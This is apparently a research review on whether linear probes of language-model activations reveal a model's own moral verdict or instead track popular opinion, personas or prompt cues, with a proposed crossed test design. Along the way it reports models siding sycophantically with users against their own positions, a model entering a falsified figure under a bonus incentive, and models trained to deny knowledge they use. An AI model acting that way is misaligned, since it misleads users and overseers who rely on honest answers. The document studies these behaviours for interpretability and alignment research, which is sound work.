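- Something may have distorted the answer. Training to please users could do this, but so could the order in which the prompt lists "yes" and "no".
- The model may have no settled verdict on the lie, in which case the answer and the probe could each have come down on either side.

When a probe and a model's answer disagree, the probe may be revealing the model's hidden verdict only if the answer is distorted in a way that conceals that verdict. An answer that changes with the order of the options is distorted, but this kind of distortion doesn't conceal a verdict.

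### Early evidence from factual questions

By 2023, researchers had found that probes often answered factual questions slightly more accurately than the models themselves, and some described the difference as lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) checked whether the disagreements looked like lies. For two early models without chat training, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, they compared each model's probability for an answer with a linear probe's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. When asked whether Sting is a police officer, for example, one model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gave "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct.

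They sorted the disagreements into three classes. In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They kept the quotation marks around this term and made no claim about intentions. In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe on others. The accuracies for GPT-J, in per cent, were as follows.

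| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Confident contradictions between the probe and the model's answer were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. They were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, which means that answers it gave a 70 per cent chance of being right were right about 70 per cent of the time.

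The last column shows that on SciQ, combining the probe with the answer improved on the answer alone by nearly one and a half times as much as the probe did. Adding the answer should not help if the probe simply read a truth that the answer concealed. The comparison also favoured the probe, which had learned from labelled examples while the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

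These classes are hard to apply to moral items because "confidently right" requires an answer key. Using the model's own verdict as the key would assume what the researcher is trying to find out. Confidence doesn't help much either, because a probe that reads popular opinion can be very confident about an act that nearly everyone condemns. If the assistant confidently accepts that act, their disagreement would look just like "deception".

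### What correctness probes follow

Later work suggests that a probe trained to detect correct answers may detect something closer to the model's own judgement of its answers. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from self-judgement by finding cases where they conflict. Four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Lu then used a separate prompt to ask each model whether it believed its answer was correct. The models sometimes rejected their own correct answers or endorsed wrong ones, such as 197 for 14 × 14.

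The simplest probe in the study was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones, with no information about the model's opinion of them. Lu computed it on one subject and tested it on the other, using only the conflict cases. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected right answers above the endorsed wrong ones. In all eight combinations of model and subject, this probe ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874 for that ordering. The activations came from the end of the answer, before the model had seen the question about its belief.

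Lu then computed one direction for correctness and another for endorsement, averaging each over both values of the other property. When tested on the other subject, the endorsement direction scored between 0.572 and 0.928, while the correctness direction always scored below 0.5. The items are unusual because the study kept only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly over eight attempts, and only judgments the model made confidently. The results therefore show which property the probe tracks when correctness and endorsement differ, but not how often they differ.

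*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* adds evidence that such a reading affects what the model does next. The researchers collected answers that a model could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but give a different birthplace when asked about her separately. They then let the model continue from each wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B took back 26 per cent of these answers on one data set and 15 per cent on another, and two other models took back fewer.

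Probes trained on unrelated questions predicted these retractions better than they predicted whether the answers were correct. Pushing the activation at the end of the answer towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all their answers, including correct ones. Pushing it towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. The probe's direction therefore affects behaviour, which most evidence about probes cannot show.

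Both studies used factual items. Their results offer some hope that a moral probe trained on other people's labels might still track what the model itself endorses. But moral labels also match popular opinion, so the probe could track that instead.

Agreement between probe and answer doesn't show that the answer is undistorted. When the model named Clinton, the probe usually agreed with the answer, although the model's replies to separate questions contradicted it. Similarly, a model that has just told a user that a lie was fine might temporarily represent the lie as fine. The probe would then agree with the answer, even if the default assistant calls the lie a small wrong whenever someone asks neutrally.

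### Twenty departures in a thousand

How much we can learn from a disagreement between probe and answer depends on how often the answer differs from the model's own verdict. Suppose that, on 1,000 yes-or-no moral items, the answer differs from the model's own verdict on 20. Popular opinion differs from that verdict on 100, independently of whether the answer does. The items then divide as follows.

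| | Answer matches own verdict | Answer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Popular opinion matches own verdict | 882 | 18 |
| Popular opinion departs from it | 98 | 2 |

A probe that reads popular opinion perfectly disagrees with the answer on 98 + 18 = 116 items. Only 18 of these, about 16 per cent, are real departures. On the 2 items where the answer and popular opinion both depart, they agree because only two answers are possible.

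A probe that reads the model's own verdict does better, but by less than one might expect. If it makes random errors on 3 per cent of items, it contradicts about 29 answers that were faithful to the model's verdict and about 19 that were not. Only 40 per cent of these roughly 49 disagreements are real departures from the verdict. A researcher who took every disagreement as showing the model's real view would be wrong more often than right, even though the probe reads that view with 97 per cent accuracy.

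In general, let $r$ be the share of items on which the answer departs from the own verdict and $e$ the share on which the probe's reading does. If the two are independent, then

$$\text{share of disagreements that are real} = \frac{r(1-e)}{r(1-e) + e(1-r)}$$

This is above one half exactly when $r$ is greater than $e$, so a disagreement should count against the answer only if the answer errs more often than the probe.

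Pressure from users can raise $r$ a great deal. If the answer departed on 200 of the 1,000 items, the probe with 3 per cent error would disagree with it on 218 items, and 89 per cent of those would be real departures. The popular-opinion probe would now disagree on 260 items, and 69 per cent of those would be real departures. So when departures are common, most of a probe's disagreements with the answer can be real departures even if the probe reads the wrong source.

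In some settings, assuming independence makes the probe look more reliable than it is. Suppose the model's answer departs from its own verdict on 20 items, always because it gives the popular answer instead. All 20 then fall among the 100 items where popular opinion differs from the verdict. The popular-opinion probe agrees with all 20 distorted answers and disagrees with the other 80, which are faithful, so none of its disagreements identifies a distorted answer. A researcher who trusted the probe would change those 80 faithful answers to match popular opinion.

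On factual tasks, disagreement between probe and answer can be a useful sign of error when the model is often wrong and the probe is good. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must keep track of which items in its prompt belong together. It scored each answer by the probe's confidence, with a minus sign when the probe and the answer disagreed. These scores separated wrong answers from right ones with AUROCs of 0.813 to 0.951 across eight models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with models' own confidence on the half of the items where each model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, where 39 per cent of those confident answers were wrong, the probes' AUROC was higher than that of the models' confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers fitted the probes. On data sets where confident answers were usually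 right, the probes added little.

Both tasks have answer keys, so the researchers could count how often the answer and the probe were wrong. To count departures from a model's own moral verdict, researchers would first have to decide how to measure that verdict.

### Distortions on the answer's side

Even when the answer is wrong, the cause can be mundane. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen3 model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument left out of its training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model appears to have information about validity that its answers don't reflect.

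However, the model's output already contained most of this information. Before it answers, a model scores every possible next word, then picks the one with the highest score. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always answered "yes". For example, if the difference is 5 for a typical valid conclusion and 3 for a typical invalid one, the model answers "yes" to both, but raising the cut-off from 0 to 4 separates them. Adjusting the cut-off raised the real model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using its activations.

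The probe still did better than the output scores, but the margin was small in larger models, at 0.010 for one with 4 billion parameters and 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The original model without chat training had a similar bias towards "yes", so training on human ratings did not create it. When "A" and "B" replaced "yes" and "no", the 4-billion-parameter model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, which is consistent with swapping the two letters. Adjusting the cut-off cannot correct a reversed ranking. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple spatial reasoning, not moral judgment.

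Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found related distortions on moral items. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten recent commercial models, in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Its basic tool is a pair of questions, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let $p_+$ be the chance that the model endorses the act when endorsing it means "yes", and $p_-$ the chance when endorsing it means "no". Then

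$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's stance and $b$ its bias. Suppose a model says "yes" 30 per cent of the time when we ask whether it approves of the white lie, and "no" 80 per cent of the time when we ask whether it opposes the lie. Then $z$ is 0.1, a slight approval, and $b$ is −0.5, a strong bias towards "no". The answers to the first question alone would suggest that the model condemns the lie, and the answers to the second that it accepts the lie. A perfect probe for the stance would disagree with the model's usual answer to the first question.

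The bias had different components in different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Most of it, −0.70, was a pull towards the word "no", and the rest was a pull towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08 in the yes-no version, presumably because a pull away from the word "yes" cancelled out a pull towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The pull towards affirming was 0.42 when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B. Reversing the question therefore does not always reveal a bias.

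These biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where it leaned strongly one way. This is a problem for studying disagreements between probes and answers, because a hidden verdict would be most interesting on contested dilemmas. Huang also found answers that depend less on the format. When models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them, two families of classifier agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses. The results also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same acts. A probe's disagreement with an answer of this kind is better evidence than its disagreement with a single "yes" or "no".

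An answer can also depend on whether the model judges an act or performs it. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses short scenarios written in two versions. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital whose emergency-room wait averages 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on reporting an average below 30. When asked which option was right for Dana, the chat model OLMo-3 7B consistently chose the honest figure. When told that it was Dana and had to choose, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

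In 19 per cent of the 126 scenarios, the model usually took an action it had judged wrong when given an incentive, compared with 10 per cent without the incentive. Part of the gap between judgement and action probably comes from the format, since the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. The scenarios also came from a set that Reblitz-Richardson had selected partly by how the model acted. The incentive increased the gap by 0.054 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.021 to 0.086) when measured using the model's probabilities, which are less noisy than its choices.

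Of two models built from the same Llama 3.1 weights, Meta's chat version had a measurable gap and another developer's version, Tulu 3, did not, so the later training seems to matter. The study used no probes, but it complicates any comparison with a probe. If a probe reads "wrong" while OLMo-3 falsifies the figure, the reading contradicts the model's action but agrees with its stated judgment.

### A case of real departures

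The best evidence for the tempting conclusion comes from contested questions with no answer key. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, collected 220 of them, including 50 moral dilemmas and 50 questions about public policy. They first had six models choose between two stances on each question six times, and took each model's most common choice as its own position. Then, in new conversations, a user mentioned leaning towards one side and asked for help thinking the question through.

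On public policy, Ministral 14B almost always sided with the user, so its answers departed from its own position when the user held the opposite one. A linear probe of its activations could still tell which side the model had chosen earlier with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53 per cent. In the terms of the earlier calculation, $r$ was large and $e$ was modest, so most disagreements between the probe and the answer would have been real departures from the model's position.

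Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether the direction affected the advice. They pushed activations away from the model's own side and scored the advice from +4 (full support for that side) to −4 (full support for the other). Qwen3.8 27B's score moved from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, though about half its replies were garbled at full strength, and Muse Glimmer 30B's score barely changed. A random push of the same size had little effect. When the prompt asked for the best case for one side, the push changed almost nothing, although the probe could still read the model's position.

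This result does not fully establish that the probe reads the model's own verdict. The researchers warn that it may partly track the assistant persona as well as the judgment. The probe also learned to detect whether the user's lean matched the model's choice, and if the model usually chooses the more popular side, a probe for "the user holds the popular view" would score similarly. The probes carried over from one subject to another, even to software questions such as whether to use REST or GraphQL, so they probably don't track only political views. But software options can also differ in popularity.

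The result may also not fully carry over from policy to morality. All six models favored their own side more than four times as strongly on the moral questions as on policy. Their moral advice should therefore differ from their own positions less often, which lowers $r$ and makes any single disagreement weaker evidence.

### When there is no verdict to reveal

Two of these models show why withholding a view is easy to confuse with being undecided. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both declined to reach a verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies on public policy. When Pradhan and colleagues made them choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. A confident probe reading for Muse might therefore reveal a view that the model withheld. The same reading for Sonnet would be hard to interpret, because a linear probe places every activation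 on one side of its cut-off or the other.

Small models often give unstable verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson asked OLMo-3 to judge each scenario nine times, once by taking its most likely answer and eight times by sampling. In 74 of 208 scenarios, the most likely answer did not make up a majority of the samples. In 58 of those 74, the model switched between an option that kept to the norm and one that broke it. Rewording a scenario changed the model's choice 30 per cent of the time. On items like these, the same probe could contradict one answer and agree with the next.

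Disagreement among probes might help to identify such items. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes on the parts of ETHICS that concern duties (deontology) and consequences (utilitarianism). They measured the conflict between the two probes on an item as

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

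where $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the two probes' scores and $c$ is a probe's confidence. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.64. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give zero, because the second probe is undecided.

The researchers then sampled items from the quarter with the most conflict and the quarter with the least, and had the model answer each sampled item ten times. Answers varied more on the high-conflict items, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. Xu and colleagues suggest that competing internal signals may make the model's choice unstable.

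A simpler possibility is that hard items confuse both the probes and the model. The study did not control for difficulty, and it lists this as a priority for future work. It also left out the middle half of the items, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be over the whole range. Two later checks weaken the proposed explanation further. The probes' scores often changed when the researchers reworded an item, and pushing activations along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B without making its moral answers more accurate. The probes also stayed confident on kinds of item where their accuracy was near chance, so a high conflict score may only mean that one of the probes was unreliable on that kind of item.

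The conflict score could still be useful as a warning that an item is unstable, whatever causes the correlation. But it gives no reason to prefer one probe's reading over the other's, or either reading over the model's answer.

### Correcting an answer and correcting the default

What a probe can correct depends on whether the model's own verdict is the answer the default assistant consistently gives or the internal state that drives its judgments.

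In the first case, the default assistant consistently calls the white lie a small wrong, but when an unhappy user pressures it, it says the lie was fine. A probe that still reads "wrong" has detected a real departure from the assistant's usual verdict. A researcher can confirm this by asking the same question neutrally, in several formats, in a new conversation, but the probe can run on every reply without those extra questions.

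Suppose training has made the assistant so reassuring that it calls the white lie fine in every neutral conversation and every format. Under the behavioural definition, that answer is the model's own verdict, so a probe that still reads "wrong" is mistaken. The probe can therefore be used to correct answers that depart from the model's default, but never the default itself.

Under the internal definition, a model can have a verdict that the default assistant never expresses, which is what many people hope a moral probe will find. To establish such a verdict, a researcher would need to show both that the probe and the answer disagree and that the internal state the probe reads as "wrong" affects the model's other judgments or its conduct.

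The steering results on contested questions come closest to evidence that a model's default answer conceals a different verdict, since they show that an internal signal can shape advice. But Pradhan and colleagues found that signal by using the models' own forced choices as labels, so it agrees with the steady answer by design. It helps explain how advice can depart from the default, but doesn't show whether the default conceals such a verdict.

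A model's actions may not resolve a disagreement between probe and answer either. OLMo-3 judged it right to enter the honest figure but entered the false one. Different internal states may therefore drive its judgments and its actions, and a probe could read either accurately.

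## Tests that tell the possible sources apart

Researchers can find out which source a moral probe reads by testing it on acts that the default assistant, the public and other characters judge differently. They can also edit the model's activations to see which answers depend on what the probe reads.

### A crossed design

Four possible sources are the default assistant's steady answer, surveyed popular opinion, the view of a persona the model is playing, and an opinion stated in the prompt. Each source either condemns an act or doesn't, which gives 16 combinations. In the white lie example, the assistant and Ruth condemn the act, while most people and Lucien don't. Writing 25 items for each combination produces a set of 400 in which no source's view predicts another's.

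Only two of the sources depend on the choice of acts, so the researcher needs four groups of 100 acts. The prompt supplies the other two sources. Each act gets a persona who would condemn or accept it and a relative who says it was wrong or fine, both assigned at random. The persona's description shouldn't mention the act, or it would also state an opinion about it. Lucien's description mentions kind lies, so a courtier who values tact above all else would be better.

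The researcher trains the probe on ordinary items, freezes it, and converts its scores on the 400 items to log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A regression then estimates how much each source contributes:

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_M M + \beta_P P + \beta_S S + \varepsilon$$

$A$, $M$, $P$ and $S$ stand for the assistant, the majority, the persona and the stated opinion. Each is +1 if that source condemns the act and −1 if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the four leave unexplained. If a probe scores 0.88 (+2 in log-odds) when the source it reads condemns an act and 0.12 (−2) when it doesn't, the coefficients would be as follows.

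| What the probe reads | $\beta_A$ | $\beta_M$ | $\beta_P$ | $\beta_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's verdict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Popular opinion | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The persona's view | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The stated opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The assistant's verdict and popular opinion equally | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A word unrelated to all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If individual scores scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 2, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, so the patterns are easy to tell apart. In an ordinary collection where the assistant and the public agreed on 99 per cent of 400 acts, the standard errors on $\beta_A$ and $\beta_M$ would be about five times as large, and the comparison between them would depend on the four acts where the assistant and the public disagreed.

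A large $\beta_S$ may mean that the probe reads Ruth's opinion, or that it correctly reads a verdict that Ruth's opinion has changed. The second is plausible because *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that models answering moral questions followed helpful and misleading nudges at nearly the same rate. On factual questions, they responded more to nudges towards the right answer. The researcher should therefore also record the model's answer under each prompt. If Ruth's remark changes the probe's output on acts where the model's answer stays the same, the probe is more likely to be reading the remark.

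Each act also needs a run with no persona and no stated opinion. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) pointed the same cue towards each of two moral options and found that a cue could work better in one direction than the other, or backfire. Without a neutral run, comparing "Ruth condemns it" with "Ruth accepts it" would not reveal these effects.

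### Finding acts on which the sources disagree

Groups where the assistant and the public disagree are the hardest to fill. If they disagree on 5 per cent of acts, finding 200 disagreements takes about 4,000 acts. If only a fifth of the disagreements go in one direction, finding 100 in that direction takes about 10,000 acts.

To distinguish a model's own verdict from popular opinion, researchers can test acts on which the two are likely to differ. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked types of wrongdoing roughly as people do, but on average judged disloyalty less severely and unfairness more severely. If researchers chose acts this way, those the model judged less severely than the public would mostly involve disloyalty, and those it judged more severely would mostly involve unfairness. A probe that only detected the topic could then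 appear to track the model's verdict or the public's. Each group therefore needs a similar mix of topics.

Existing opinion polls cover too few acts. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, based on a May 2026 US poll, covers only 20 behaviours. Some have no clear majority, such as abortion, which 49 per cent of adults call acceptable and 41 per cent call wrong. Democrats are 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept it. Opinion also changes, with acceptance of five behaviours falling by six to nine points in a year.

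The country matters even more. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) gives results for nine behaviours in 25 countries. These are the percentages of adults who consider four of those behaviours morally unacceptable ("morally wrong" in the American version).

| Country | Gambling | Using marijuana | Homosexuality | Drinking alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
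| United States | 29 | 23 | 39 | 16 |
| Germany | 32 | 25 | 5 | 11 |
| Italy | 71 | 50 | 12 | 33 |
| South Korea | 78 | 80 | 56 | 23 |
| Indonesia | 89 | 91 | 93 | 83 |

A researcher could vary popular opinion while keeping the act the same by setting a story about gambling in Germany or in Italy, where opinions on gambling differ. The setting might also change the assistant's verdict, so the researcher would have to measure it separately for each country.

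The two polls also treat the answer "not a moral issue" differently. Pew offers it as an option, and 43 per cent of Australians choose it for gambling, while 33 per cent call gambling unacceptable and 25 per cent acceptable. Gallup (2026) records it only when someone volunteers it, which hardly anyone does when asked about changing one's gender. So even when most people don't call an act wrong, fewer than half may call it acceptable.

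Everyday dilemmas are closer to the acts that users ask about. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) has 135 dilemmas with measured majority and minority verdicts, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) sorts dilemmas by how far people agree. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has 680 scenarios in which neither of two actions is clearly better and 687 easier ones. A researcher could survey the public about a selection of these.

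Scherrer and colleagues also offer a way to measure how steady a model's answer is. They put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three question templates and two orders of the actions, and averaged how often each model chose each action. A model that averages 50 per cent may be undecided in every form, or it may choose one action 90 per cent of the time in three forms and 10 per cent in the other three. They therefore also measured consistency across forms and uncertainty within each form. Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, although some had clear preferences.

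When the assistant hedges, fewer acts can be used in the test. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that "no one at fault" was the least stable verdict, changing 30.2 per cent of the time overall when the scenario was edited. Discarding acts with unstable verdicts would probably remove many of those on which the assistant and the public disagree. The alternative is to replace $A$ with a number between −1 and +1, based on how often the assistant condemns the act.

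Models can also be wrong about what people think. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), the models rated most topics as more acceptable than respondents to international surveys did, and their ratings varied less between countries. A probe for popular opinion can read only the model's estimate of that opinion, and errors in the estimate can make the probe look better than it is.

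Suppose the model correctly estimates popular opinion whenever the public agrees with the assistant, but mistakes the assistant's view for the public's on 40 per cent of the acts where they disagree. A probe that reads only this estimate would have a $\beta_M$ of 1.2 and a $\beta_A$ of 0.8, so it would seem to be partly reading the assistant's verdict. To catch this, the researcher can ask the model what most people think of each act and add its answers to the regression.

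Unknown confounders threaten $\beta_A$ and $\beta_M$ more than the other coefficients. Personas and stated opinions are assigned at random, so no hidden property of the acts should correlate with them. The assistant's verdict and popular opinion depend on the act, so anything that tends to correlate with them, such as whether the act is illegal or how vividly the text describes the victim, can produce the same coefficient. Matched non-moral pairs and the likelihood and compliance tests for lie detectors cover some known confounders, but a regression can't adjust for unmeasured ones.

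### Three questions about one act

An intervention can test whether the model uses what the probe reads. Let $\hat w$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. A researcher can remove the direction from an activation $x$ or add more of it:

$$x_{\text{removed}} = x - (x \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w, \qquad x_{\text{added}} = x + c\,\hat w$$

The researcher then asks the default assistant three questions about each act: "Is this wrong?", "Do most people think this is wrong?" and "Would Lucien think it wrong?" For each question, the researcher measures the change in the log-odds of "yes".

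| "Is this wrong?" | "Do most people think so?" | "Would Lucien think so?" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Little change | Little change | The direction contributes to the assistant's verdict |
| Little change | Changes | Little change | It represents popular opinion, which the verdict doesn't rely on |
| Changes | Changes | Little change | The verdict relies on popular opinion, or the estimate of popular opinion relies on the verdict |
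| Little change | Little change | Changes | It represents the view ascribed to Lucien |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | It represents evaluation in general, or favours the word "yes" |

The pattern in the third row is why an effect on "Is this wrong?" doesn't settle the source. Suppose a model bases its verdicts on an estimate of what most people think, and adding 1 to that estimate raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1.5 on "Is this wrong?" and by 3 on "Do most people think this is wrong?" A researcher who asked only the first question would find a clear effect and might conclude that the probe reads the model's own verdict, when it reads the estimate of popular opinion. The difference would matter for any act where the model overrides popular opinion.

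When all three answers change, the researcher can ask "Is this acceptable?" A direction that represents evaluation should lower the log-odds of "yes", while one that only favours the word "yes" should raise them. Even if the log-odds fall, this doesn't show whose evaluation the direction represents. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether models have any representation of good or bad that attaches only to themselves.

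The questions must be worded so that a model doesn't answer one as if it were another. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compared what models said people should get with what they said people were likely to get. When the researchers deleted "likely" from the second question but kept "In the real world", the difference between GPT-OSS 120B's answers to the two questions fell from 0.51 to 0.06. "In a survey of American adults, would more than half call this wrong?" is therefore safer than "Do people think this is wrong?" For the question about Lucien, a useful phrase is "regardless of your own opinion", which *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses in a prompt asking which option fits another person's outlook.

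### Which standards for belief apply?

A direction that changes only the assistant's verdict might still be too narrow or erratic to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly true on questions whose answers we know and expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where an interpreter would start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. They exclude claims such as "humans have free will" because these aren't settled, and the same reasoning excludes most contested moral claims. The peanut cookies example could be the moral equivalent of the question about chairs, but a probe for nearly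 any of the possible sources would get it right.

A researcher could require a probe to match the assistant's steady answers instead of the truth, but this would work only under the behavioural definition of the model's own verdict.

Coherence tests are easier to apply because they don't require known correct answers. A probe's readings should stay the same when the researcher rewords a claim, and they should be logically consistent when claims are combined. For example, a probe shouldn't be more confident that "the lie and the theft were both wrong" than that the lie was wrong. These tests can expose an unreliable probe, but they may not show whether it reads the model's own verdict or the view of a character like Ruth, whose opinions may also be coherent.

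Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. A researcher could train a probe on lying and stealing and test it on broken promises. Herrmann and Levinstein adopt this standard partly for convenience, since a state that works differently in every domain would be hard to find and interpret. They mention weak evidence that even truth may not meet it, because the direction that represents truth in a model can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. If a moral probe failed this test, the model might have several narrow verdicts. Passing would not rule out that the probe was reading popular opinion.

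The use standard requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. For factual beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein check whether the model performs worse after researchers make a true belief false, for example by recommending a newspaper to keep off the rain. Moral verdicts have no comparable measure of success, so a researcher can only check whether the assistant's judgments and conduct change as the edit implies, and whether its answers about other people stay the same. This standard separates the model's verdict from Ruth's view better than the other three do. It still depends on the question, because the model should use its representation of Ruth's view when a user asks about Ruth.

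### Models trained to answer by character

Researchers could trust all these tests more if they could first try them on a model whose sources they had built in. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models for non-moral questions. They fine-tuned eight models separately on 12 data sets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

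The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also what the model will say, so a probe could learn either. On Bob's prompts, the two come apart. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's a probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

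The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap between the floor (a probe trained on Bob's labels) and the ceiling (a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts). In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method's AUROC was then 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

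These results come from relatively early layers, because probes of later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. Two probes of the same model could read different sources just because they read different layers. CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap in the hardest test when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when it learned from all the data, including Bob's. The drop matters because the main advantage of CCS is supposed to be that it can train on untrusted answers without labels.

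A moral version would need a different standard of correctness. Mallen and colleagues could treat Alice's answers as the model's knowledge because they were true and the model had mostly learned the facts beforehand. On a moral question, Alice's verdict is only another character's view. Researchers could instead fine-tune the model so that the default assistant reverses its verdict on a random half of the disputed acts and Bob gives the popular answer. The assistant's verdict would then no longer correlate with hidden properties of the acts, which would remove the main weakness of $\beta_A$.

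However, fine-tuning might change only what the assistant says. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. The best way to extract it was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This method requires no access to activations, so a moral probe should have to outperform it.

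*Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests a way to check how deeply training has changed a model, which is to tell the model that it was fine-tuned on false facts and then apply truth probes. In that study, the warning lowered the readings more for false facts given in a prompt than for those learned in training. *Social Priors* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B that each treated one of four sets of claims as true. It used a probe fitted to the original model and then frozen, so that the probe could not learn the new labels. It also negated the claims, which should lower the reading for the set a model accepts and raise it for the three it rejects.

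Researchers can also look for unusual activations instead of reading an answer. Mallen and colleagues' detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors and found that none worked for every model and task. Even a reliable detector would show only that something had changed, not whose view the model was giving.

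### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have varied all four sources independently on moral items. Zhu and colleagues varied a character's belief independently of the truth, but in factual stories. The study that gave Llama 3.1 8B liberal and conservative personas used moral items, but it didn't vary popular opinion or a stated opinion separately.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) ran a crossed test with moral items and steering, but its two factors were whether a question appealed to rules or consequences and whether the answer permitted the act. Pushing a Qwen model's activations along one direction raised overall accuracy from 61.3 to 65.0 per cent. On items where the answer permitted the act because of its consequences, accuracy rose from 18.3 to 31.7 per cent. The overall average hid most of that gain, so results for each combination are worth reporting separately.

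The closest test for separating the assistant's view from a persona's uses preferences between tasks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a story. They used these choices to calculate how much each model favoured each task, then trained a linear probe to predict that value when the model had no persona. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the models' preferences at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

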